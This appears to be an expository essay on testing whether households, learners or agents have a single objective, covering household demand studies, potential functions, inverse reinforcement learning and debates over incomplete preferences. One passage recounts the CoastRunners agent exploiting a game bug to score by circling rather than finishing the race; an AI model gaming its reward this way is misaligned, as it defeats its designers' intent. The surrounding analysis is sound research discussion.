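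Browning and Chiappori fitted demand equations to a series of Canadian household spending surveys and tested the fitted matrices. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. For couples, they also rejected *income pooling*, the prediction that a household's purchases depend on its total income and not on which partner receives it. A single household utility function implies income pooling, but a couple whose balance of power depends on who earns the money would violate it. They did not reject any of the restrictions that follow from efficiency, including the rank-one form.

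This pattern is what one would expect if individuals have utility functions and couples bargain, but people's tastes could also explain part of it. Each survey covered different households, and the demand equations describe the average purchases of households with the same prices and income. Suppose that every household has its own utility function and a symmetric Slutsky matrix. The matrix for their average demand differs from the average of their matrices by

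$$-\operatorname{Cov}\left(\xi_j,\ \frac{\partial\xi_i}{\partial m}\right),$$

where the covariance is taken across households. If those who buy a lot of petrol tend to spend extra income on restaurants, but those who eat out a lot don't spend extra income on petrol, the average fails symmetry with no bargaining at all. The rank-one form doesn't exclude this explanation. If tastes vary along a single dimension, and both purchases and income responses change in proportion to it, the covariance also has rank one. Diverse tastes would have to distort the results for couples more than those for singles, which is possible, but income pooling gives an independent reason to believe that power matters. The contrast between couples and singles also depends on the tests being about equally sensitive in both groups.

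### Partners who don't cooperate

The rank-one form is evidence of efficiency only if inefficient couples would violate it. In a preliminary paper, *Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models*, Lechene and Preston (2000) examined couples in which each partner controls a separate income and decides what to buy given what the other buys. Some goods are private and others, such as heating, benefit both partners. These couples are usually inefficient, because each partner ignores the other's benefit from shared goods.

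If both partners contribute to every shared good, the Slutsky matrix is symmetric plus a matrix of rank at most two. Each partner's purchases adjust to the other's, and each adjustment adds a rank-one term. So with enough goods, the data could in principle be used to distinguish such couples from efficient ones. With ten goods, the rank-two form imposes only 10 equations, compared with 21 for the rank-one form, and with fewer than seven goods it imposes none.

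The result covers a narrow set of couples. Both partners face the same prices, so they can agree on the amounts of several shared goods only if they would trade them off at the same rate. With only one shared good, there is no such trade-off to disagree about. Lechene and Preston assume that the partners have the same preferences among shared goods and that these preferences don't depend on private consumption. If one partner contributes nothing to some of the shared goods, Lechene and Preston expect a departure of higher rank.

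The test also can't detect some uncooperative couples. The rank falls to one if the partners have identical preferences, or if they divide extra spending on private goods in the same proportions. With *Cobb-Douglas* preferences, under which people spend a fixed share of their income on each good, the departure disappears and the couple looks like a single consumer. Failing to reject the rank-one form is therefore only moderate evidence for efficiency.

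When partners who don't cooperate both contribute to every shared good, shifting some income from one to the other doesn't change what the household buys, provided that both still contribute afterwards. The partner who gains income contributes more, the other contributes less, and the totals stay the same. Browning and Chiappori's couples violated income pooling, so this kind of non-cooperation can't fully explain their choices, whatever the rank of their matrix. Non-cooperation in which one partner pays for some shared goods alone remains a possible explanation.

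### Russian households, one at a time

Browning and Chiappori's tests depend on the form they assumed for the demand equations, which could be wrong even if the theory is right. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, avoided assuming a form by testing the purchase data directly. They also tested each household separately, so differences in taste between households could not produce a failure.

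Their test is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. A household reveals that it prefers one bundle to another by buying the first when the second cost no more. If a chain of these preferences leads from bundle $A$ to bundle $B$, the household must not have bought $B$ when $A$ was strictly cheaper. This is a no-cycle condition for a finite list of purchases. Unlike Ville's axiom, it excludes the consumer who buys the worst bundle she can afford. A household passes exactly when some well-behaved utility function would explain everything it bought.

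Cherchye and colleagues studied 108 people living alone and 148 couples without children or other relatives at home, using a Russian survey that visited the same homes eight times between 1994 and 2003. Everyone had a job, and the purchases covered 21 goods, from bread to rent. All the singles passed, but 31 of the couples (21%) failed.

Cherchye and colleagues conclude that individual tastes stayed constant, since the singles passed, and that the couples failed because power shifted between the partners. They then tested whether two utility functions could explain each couple's purchases, and no couple failed.

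How much these results mean depends on how often someone without a utility function would fail the tests. The researchers simulated couples who divided their actual budgets at random among the goods. On average, only 12.6% of these random couples failed the test for a single utility function, because eight purchases give few opportunities for contradiction. At that rate, about 19 of the 148 real couples would have failed if they had chosen at random, but 31 did. The 117 couples who passed are therefore no evidence that most couples share a utility function. The singles' results are more informative, because none of them failed. If the test were equally sensitive for singles, about 14 of the 108 would have failed by choosing at random, and the chance of no failures would be less than one in a million.

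The test for two utility functions hardly ever catches anyone. Cherchye and colleagues tried a series of versions in which the partners divide each period's budget in one of two fixed ratios and may swap shares between periods:

| Division of the budget | Couples that fail (of 148) | Random choosers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 (one utility function) | 31 | 12.6% |
| 49.5 : 50.5 | 19 | 11.7% |
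| 49 : 51 | 16 | 10.2% |
| 47 : 53 | 5 | 5.9% |
| 45 : 55 | 1 | 4.1% |
| 40 : 60 | 0 | 2.2% |
| 0 : 100 | 0 | 0.05% |

In the last version, one partner decides everything in some periods and the other in the rest. Random purchases fit this description 99.95% of the time. The general test allows every division in the table and many more, so it must be even weaker. All couples passed it, but that is almost no evidence that they bargain efficiently.

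Cherchye and colleagues give more weight to the chance that at least one household in a random sample would fail, which is 96% for the 40 : 60 version. That makes it unlikely that all 148 couples chose at random, but it can't show that any particular couple has two consistent utility functions.

The table also shows that many of the couples' contradictions were small. Twelve of the 31 couples that failed at 50 : 50 pass at 49.5 : 50.5. This change is equivalent to making each period's bundle 1% larger or smaller before looking for contradictions, so errors of about that size in the recorded purchases could have caused these failures. Errors that large are plausible, since the survey recorded each household's consumption for a single week and the researchers used average prices for each region. But the singles' purchases came from the same survey, and none of the singles failed.

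To make the test more sensitive, Cherchye and colleagues allowed power to shift only where a couple's purchases would otherwise contradict a single utility function. Random choosers then failed more than 10% of the time in every version, but still no couple failed the 0 : 100 version. However, the shift points came from the same purchases being tested. If a couple's record splits into two periods that are each free of contradictions, it passes the 0 : 100 version automatically, because we can assign one period to each partner. A fairer test would date the shifts by something other than purchases, such as a change in which partner earns more, and check whether the contradictions appear at those dates.

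## What a passed or failed test says about a single objective

Suppose that a learner, an agent or a household passes one of these tests. To conclude that it has a single objective, we need three premises:

1. The recorded variables are the right state.
2. The motion descends a potential in those variables.
3. The potential is what the system pursues.

The tests address only the second premise. A system can satisfy that premise with no objective or with several, and can violate it with exactly one. The first premise matters because a poor choice of variables can make a system fail when it should pass, or make failure impossible.

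### Potentials without a single goal

A ball that rolls through thick syrup moves down the slope of the ground, so its height is a potential. The ball satisfies the first two premises but doesn't pursue anything. If we put a fence across its path, it comes to rest against the fence, even if a short detour would take it further down.

Compare a walker who heads for a café by the shortest route at one metre per second. Let $T$ be the length in metres of the route she has left. Each metre she walks shortens it by a metre, and no other direction would shorten it faster, so her velocity is exactly $-\nabla T$ wherever the shortest route is unique. She passes the test, and she does have a goal. When she is one metre from the door, someone puts up a straight ten-metre fence across her path, with its middle halfway between her and the door. $T$ jumps from 1 to about 10, and as she walks to the end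 of the fence, her straight-line distance from the door grows from 1 metre to about 5. The café is still her goal, but the potential has changed. $T$ depends on the goal, the obstacles and her skill at finding routes, and we can't separate these by watching her in one setting.

A potential can also combine several goals. Suppose engineers train a learner with two parameters on two tasks at once, by descending the sum of the losses

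$$\ell_1=\tfrac12(x-1)^2+\tfrac12y^2,\qquad \ell_2=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12(y-1)^2.$$

The sum is $(x-\tfrac12)^2+(y-\tfrac12)^2+\tfrac12$, so the learner moves exactly as if it had a single loss with its minimum at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If it starts at $(1,0)$, where it does the first task perfectly, its loss on that task rises from 0 to 0.25 while the sum falls from 1 to 0.5. We can't tell from the motion that there are two losses, because any function is a sum of two others in infinitely many ways. We could tell by changing the training, since doubling the weight of the first task moves the minimum to $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$.

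### One objective without a potential

A robot patrols the four corners of a square building and takes one minute to walk from each corner to the next. Intruders appear at random times and corners and stay until the robot arrives. The robot's only objective is to keep their average stay short. If it keeps circling in the same direction, it visits each corner every four minutes, and the average stay is 2 minutes. No route does better. The robot makes one visit a minute, so the corners can't all have shorter gaps between visits, and uneven gaps are worse because more intruders arrive during the long ones. If the robot instead walks from the first corner to the fourth and then retraces its path, the average stay is 2.33 minutes.

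The best patrol therefore circles forever and fails Kolmogorov's criterion as badly as possible. Expanding the state to include the time since each corner was last visited doesn't help, because these times also repeat every four minutes once the robot has settled into its route. The robot could pass by tossing a coin at the first corner to choose the direction of each lap. A recording of its positions would then look the same forwards and backwards, but the robot would do its job less well, because the average stay would rise to 2.125 minutes.

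Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Instead of finishing the course, it exploited a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. An observer who recorded the boat's position would have found circulation, even though the designers trained the agent on a single reward.

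In both cases, the objective's rewards for moves around a loop don't cancel. If the reward for each move were exactly the drop in some potential, the rewards around any loop would add up to zero and circling would gain nothing, but the boat earned points on every lap.

A learner can also go round in circles because its target moves. Suppose a learner always descends half its squared distance to a target $a$, so that $\dot x=a-x$, and the target moves round the unit circle at the rate $\omega$. The learner ends up circling too, at a radius of $1/\sqrt{1+\omega^2}$. At $\omega=1$ the radius is 0.71 and the learner trails the target by 45 degrees. It has a single aim, to reach the target, but no fixed potential explains its path. Adding the target to the state doesn't repair this, because the target affects the learner's speed and the learner doesn't affect the target's. The learner passes only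 if we hold the target still. (Momentum, or noise that is stronger in some directions than others, can also make a learner with one loss fail, as we saw.)

### Variables that make failure impossible

Adding variables to the state can make any system pass, and time is the easiest one to add. If the state includes a clock reading $t$, the function $-t$ always decreases, so every system has a strict Lyapunov function. Because $t$ only increases, the system never returns to an earlier state and passes any test that only forbids cycles. By the theorem of Bárta, Chill and Fašangová, its motion is also steepest descent in some metric.

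The exact-slope test still works when a clock is added to the state. For the spiral, the clock adds a row and a column of zeros to the Jacobian, but the cross-derivatives $-w$ and $w$ remain unequal, so the spiral still fails. Measuring these derivatives requires several runs that pass through different states at the same clock reading. With only one run, adding a clock again guarantees a pass.

Recording the full history in the state has the same effect. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this lets their results cover people whose choices depend on the past. It is harmless in an impossibility proof, but it would ruin a cycle test, because a state that contains a growing history never repeats.

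Some added variables are legitimate, though. Suppose a woman pays a small fee to swap her umbrella for sunglasses on sunny days and pays again to swap back when it rains. If we record only what she owns, she seems to trade in circles and lose money for nothing. If we also record the weather, a simple utility function explains every trade. Unlike a clock, the weather repeats, so she could still have failed the test by swapping in both directions in the same weather. We should therefore prefer variables whose values recur, and choose them before we know the result.

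### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Machine learning researchers face the same problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where they try to infer a reward function from an agent's *policy*, the rule that gives its action in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the observed policy is optimal and describe all the reward functions that would make it so. There are usually many. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme example of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. This reward is the counterpart of a constant Lyapunov function, which never increases whatever the system does.

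Ng and Russell choose among the rewards by picking one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule excludes the zero reward when another is available, but it gives no further evidence about what the agent wants. Observing the agent in many different environments would narrow the choice much further if the agent acts optimally in all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption of optimality, since people make systematic mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi=p(R)$, and many pairs produce the same one:

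- A planner that ignores its reward function and always produces $\pi$ works with any $R$, including zero.
- A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward works if $R$ is 1 for the action that $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for every other action.
- A planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward works if we reverse the sign of that $R$.

If a reward and a planner together fit the observed behavior, so do the opposite reward and a planner that responds to rewards in the opposite way. A man who walks to a café every morning may like coffee and plan well, or he may hate coffee and reliably choose what he hates. Watching him in more environments can't show which is true, because both descriptions give the same predictions everywhere.

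Preferring simple explanations does not seem to rule out the strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, since we can compute the policy from the pair. The three pairs in the list are close to this minimum, because a few extra instructions turn the policy into any of them. A realistic account of a person's biases and wishes would need a longer program. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so the opposite reward is nearly as simple as the original. This conclusion seems hard to avoid for ordinary programming languages, but the argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the language and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.

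This could have serious consequences for an assistant that acts on an inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues for the case where every reward function remains possible. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its *regret*, the return it gives up compared with the best policy, is at least half the largest regret possible. Doing better requires an assumption about the person's planner or reward that can't be learned from observation.

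Tests for a potential do make such an assumption, namely that the planner always moves down the steepest slope, at a speed equal to the slope. Given this planner, most fields have no potential, so a system can fail the test, and any potential that does exist is unique up to a constant. If we can choose the metric after seeing the motion, we are in effect choosing the planner to fit, and failure becomes almost impossible. The assumption also leaves the third premise open, since a system that descends $U$ moves exactly like one that wants to climb $U$ and gets every step wrong. The second reading makes no sense for a ball, but it is reasonable to consider for a person with a bad habit.

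### Committees with vetoes

A group of people can avoid cycles without having a utility function. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, argued this in a post called *Why Subagents?*, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, return to it with an example. Two friends, John and David, share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
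|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Two people share a pizza and accept an offer to trade it for another only if both prefer the new one. Every accepted trade raises both utilities, so no series of trades can lead back to an earlier pizza, and nobody can exploit them through a cycle of trades.

Yet no utility function describes their decisions. They will trade mushroom for pepperoni, but they won't trade anchovy for either, or either for anchovy. If refusing to trade in both directions meant that two toppings were equally good, then mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, but they prefer pepperoni. Their preferences are *incomplete*, which is different from being indifferent. An indifferent person would accept the anchovy pizza if it came with a free olive, but John would still block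 the trade.

Some functions do rise with every trade the friends accept, such as the sum of their utilities or David's utility alone. But both would also rise if the friends traded mushroom for anchovy, which they refuse to do. Like Lyapunov functions, these functions limit where a system can go but don't determine where it goes.

When members of a group can veto a swap, the group's final pizza can depend on the order of the offers. If they start with cheese and someone offers mushroom and then anchovy, they keep the mushroom. If the anchovy comes first, they keep the anchovy. We can therefore detect the vetoes by restarting the group from the same pizza and reversing the order of the offers, although a person who is attached to whatever she already has would behave the same way.

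Wentworth's original example was a financial market. Each trader has a utility function and refuses trades that would make him worse off, so outsiders can't easily exploit the market. But which trades the market will accept depends on how earlier trades divided the wealth among the traders. Wentworth argued that we can describe a system as a committee of this kind whenever it has incomplete preferences and nobody can exploit it. The description doesn't show that the system has separate parts. The woman with the umbrella would look like a committee even if she were merely too lazy to make some comparisons.

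### Contracts between the members

Wentworth and Lorell now think that such committees have a reason to become single utility maximisers, because their members can make a contract. They credit this idea to Nate Soares. John agrees to let the committee trade mushroom for anchovy, and David agrees to let it trade anchovy for pepperoni. The committee then ranks all the toppings in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If both trades happen equally often, the friends get as much anchovy as before and have exchanged some mushroom for pepperoni, which they both prefer.

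If one kind of trade is more common, the contract may need a lottery. Suppose the friends have mushroom on 50 of 100 evenings and could trade it for anchovy on 20 of those. On the other 50 they have anchovy, which they could always trade for pepperoni. Without a contract, David's total utility is 200 and John's is 150. If both drop their vetoes, they get 30 mushroom, 20 anchovy and 50 pepperoni pizzas. John's total rises to 230, but David's falls to 190, so David wouldn't sign. They can instead agree in advance that John drops his veto and that a lottery decides whether David drops his for the whole period, with a probability of 0.4 that he does. On average, 20 anchovy pizzas then become pepperoni. The expected totals are 220 for David and 170 for John, so both gain.

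The same construction works whenever a committee prefers $B$ to $A$ and can't compare a third option with either. Wentworth and Lorell show how to group the options into levels when there are no such triples, and the level number is then a utility function. So a committee that keeps improving its contracts should end up with a utility function. Most economists believe that real markets don't behave like a single maximiser. If that is true, Wentworth and Lorell argue, there should be money to be made by arranging the missing contracts.

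They also list weak points in their argument. The members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless somebody else, such as a designer, sets their preferences in advance. Members who looked ahead while trading might accept a mushroom pizza in the hope of exchanging it later, and its value would fall as time ran out. The utility function would then depend on time as well as topping, and adding time makes a cycle test easy to pass. The members may also disagree about which offers to expect, and then there may be no lottery they both like.

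Even if the argument succeeds, a group bound by a contract still consists of several people. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* points out that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi applies here. Suppose that each member maximises the expected value of some utility function, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions, as in the case of the learner with two losses. A group that coordinates well enough to pass the test therefore has a single utility function that combines several people's wishes.

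### Avoiding losses without a complete ranking

Other critics doubt that the committee needs a contract at all. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects to a common belief that agents who don't maximise expected utility will pursue *dominated strategies*, which leave them worse off by their own preferences than another available strategy would. He checked the theorems cited for this belief and found that none of them states it. In the best known, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. One axiom is that the preferences are complete, so the theorem can't be used to prove completeness.

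In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argues that the friends lose out only because they judge each trade on its own. He suggests that they instead reject any series of trades if another available series is at least as good for every member and better for one, and pick any of the rest. If the friends have mushroom and know that they can trade it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, they must make at least the first trade under this rule, because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Once they have anchovy, they may keep it or trade again, since neither anchovy nor pepperoni is better for both. They avoid the loss and still have no general preference between the two. An agent that doesn't look ahead would miss out on the pepperoni, but it wouldn't notice the loss, so it would have no reason to change its preferences.

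Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that they can use probabilities. Suppose that if the friends trade mushroom for anchovy, they have an even chance of then being offered pepperoni, which they plan to accept. John's expected utility from trading is 2, the same as from keeping the mushroom, and David's is 2.5 instead of 1. Keeping the mushroom is therefore dominated, and they should trade. If the chance is smaller, John expects to lose by trading, and the rule allows either choice.

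Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a general result of this kind. His rule tells an agent to choose among its currently acceptable plans, avoiding any that another of them strictly dominated earlier. Agents who follow it never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and don't need complete preferences. Petersen also argues that such an agent won't gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, provided it meets no unforeseen options. If it does meet some, it may lose some of its freedom, but at least one option in each group of comparable options stays open to arbitrary choice. This last result requires that the options fall into separate groups, with comparisons only inside each group. The pizzas don't, because both friends rank sausage above anchovy and mushroom but can't agree on how to rank those two.

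The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects to policies that rely on memory. Suppose an agent turns down an option $A$, and later has to choose between a slightly worse version of $A$ and something it can't compare with either. A policy that avoids losses has to rule out the worse version because $A$ was once available. Gustafsson argues that $A$ gives the agent no reason to choose one way or the other once it is no longer available. This is partly a dispute about what counts as the state. If the state is only what the agent has and can still get, the policy is inconsistent because it makes different choices in the same state, but it becomes consistent if the state also includes the rejected options.

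Wentworth further objects that once an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences. Petersen's own example is a mule that can't compare hay with water and picks one arbitrarily. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, and from one recording we would conclude that it prefers hay. To find out that it has no preference, we would have to put it back midway between the two many times, and also move the hay a little closer or add a little more of it.

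So an agent that never wastes anything may still have incomplete preferences. But not every group behaves like a committee, since a contract or a far-sighted designer can make a group look like one maximiser. Even an efficient couple may have no single utility function if prices shift the balance of power between them, though a contract signed in advance could have prevented that.

### A test protocol

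A test should therefore vary the system's circumstances as well as record its motion. The following protocol puts the earlier precautions in order:

1. Fix the state variables, their units and the time step before looking at the data. Leave out clocks, counters and full histories. Decide which variables are velocities, and check whether what follows a given state depends on how the system got there. If it does, a variable is missing.
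2. Perturb the system. Push one variable at a time and measure how the speeds of the others change, which gives the Jacobian directly. Hold moving targets still. Restart the system many times from the same state, and present the same offers in different orders.
3. Close loops. Choose short and long ones in advance, including some around any region that the system never enters. Report the circulation or affinity of each loop with its error, and count frequent moves that never happen in reverse as evidence of circulation.
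4. Compare the results with null models. A simulated gradient system with the same noise and amount of data shows how much circulation to expect from sampling error. A generator that ignores its input shows how easily a system without a goal would pass. A simulated pair with two utility functions shows whether the data could distinguish one objective from two, as random shoppers did for the tests on households.
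5. Use the recovered potential to predict behaviour in new situations. Write the predictions down before changing anything.

Only the last step addresses the third premise, and it should use changes for which rival explanations predict different behaviour. If we move the café, the walker should change direction at once. If we put up a fence, she should go round it, whereas the ball should stop. If we drop the second task from the training of the learner with two losses, it should move from $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ to $(1,0)$, which we would not predict from the combined potential alone.

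Each of these predictions assumes both an objective and a way of pursuing it, such as taking the shortest route. If the walker goes the long way round the fence, she may have a different goal, or she may not have seen the short way. One failed prediction isn't enough to tell which, so it helps to test her route-finding separately, for example by telling her where to go.
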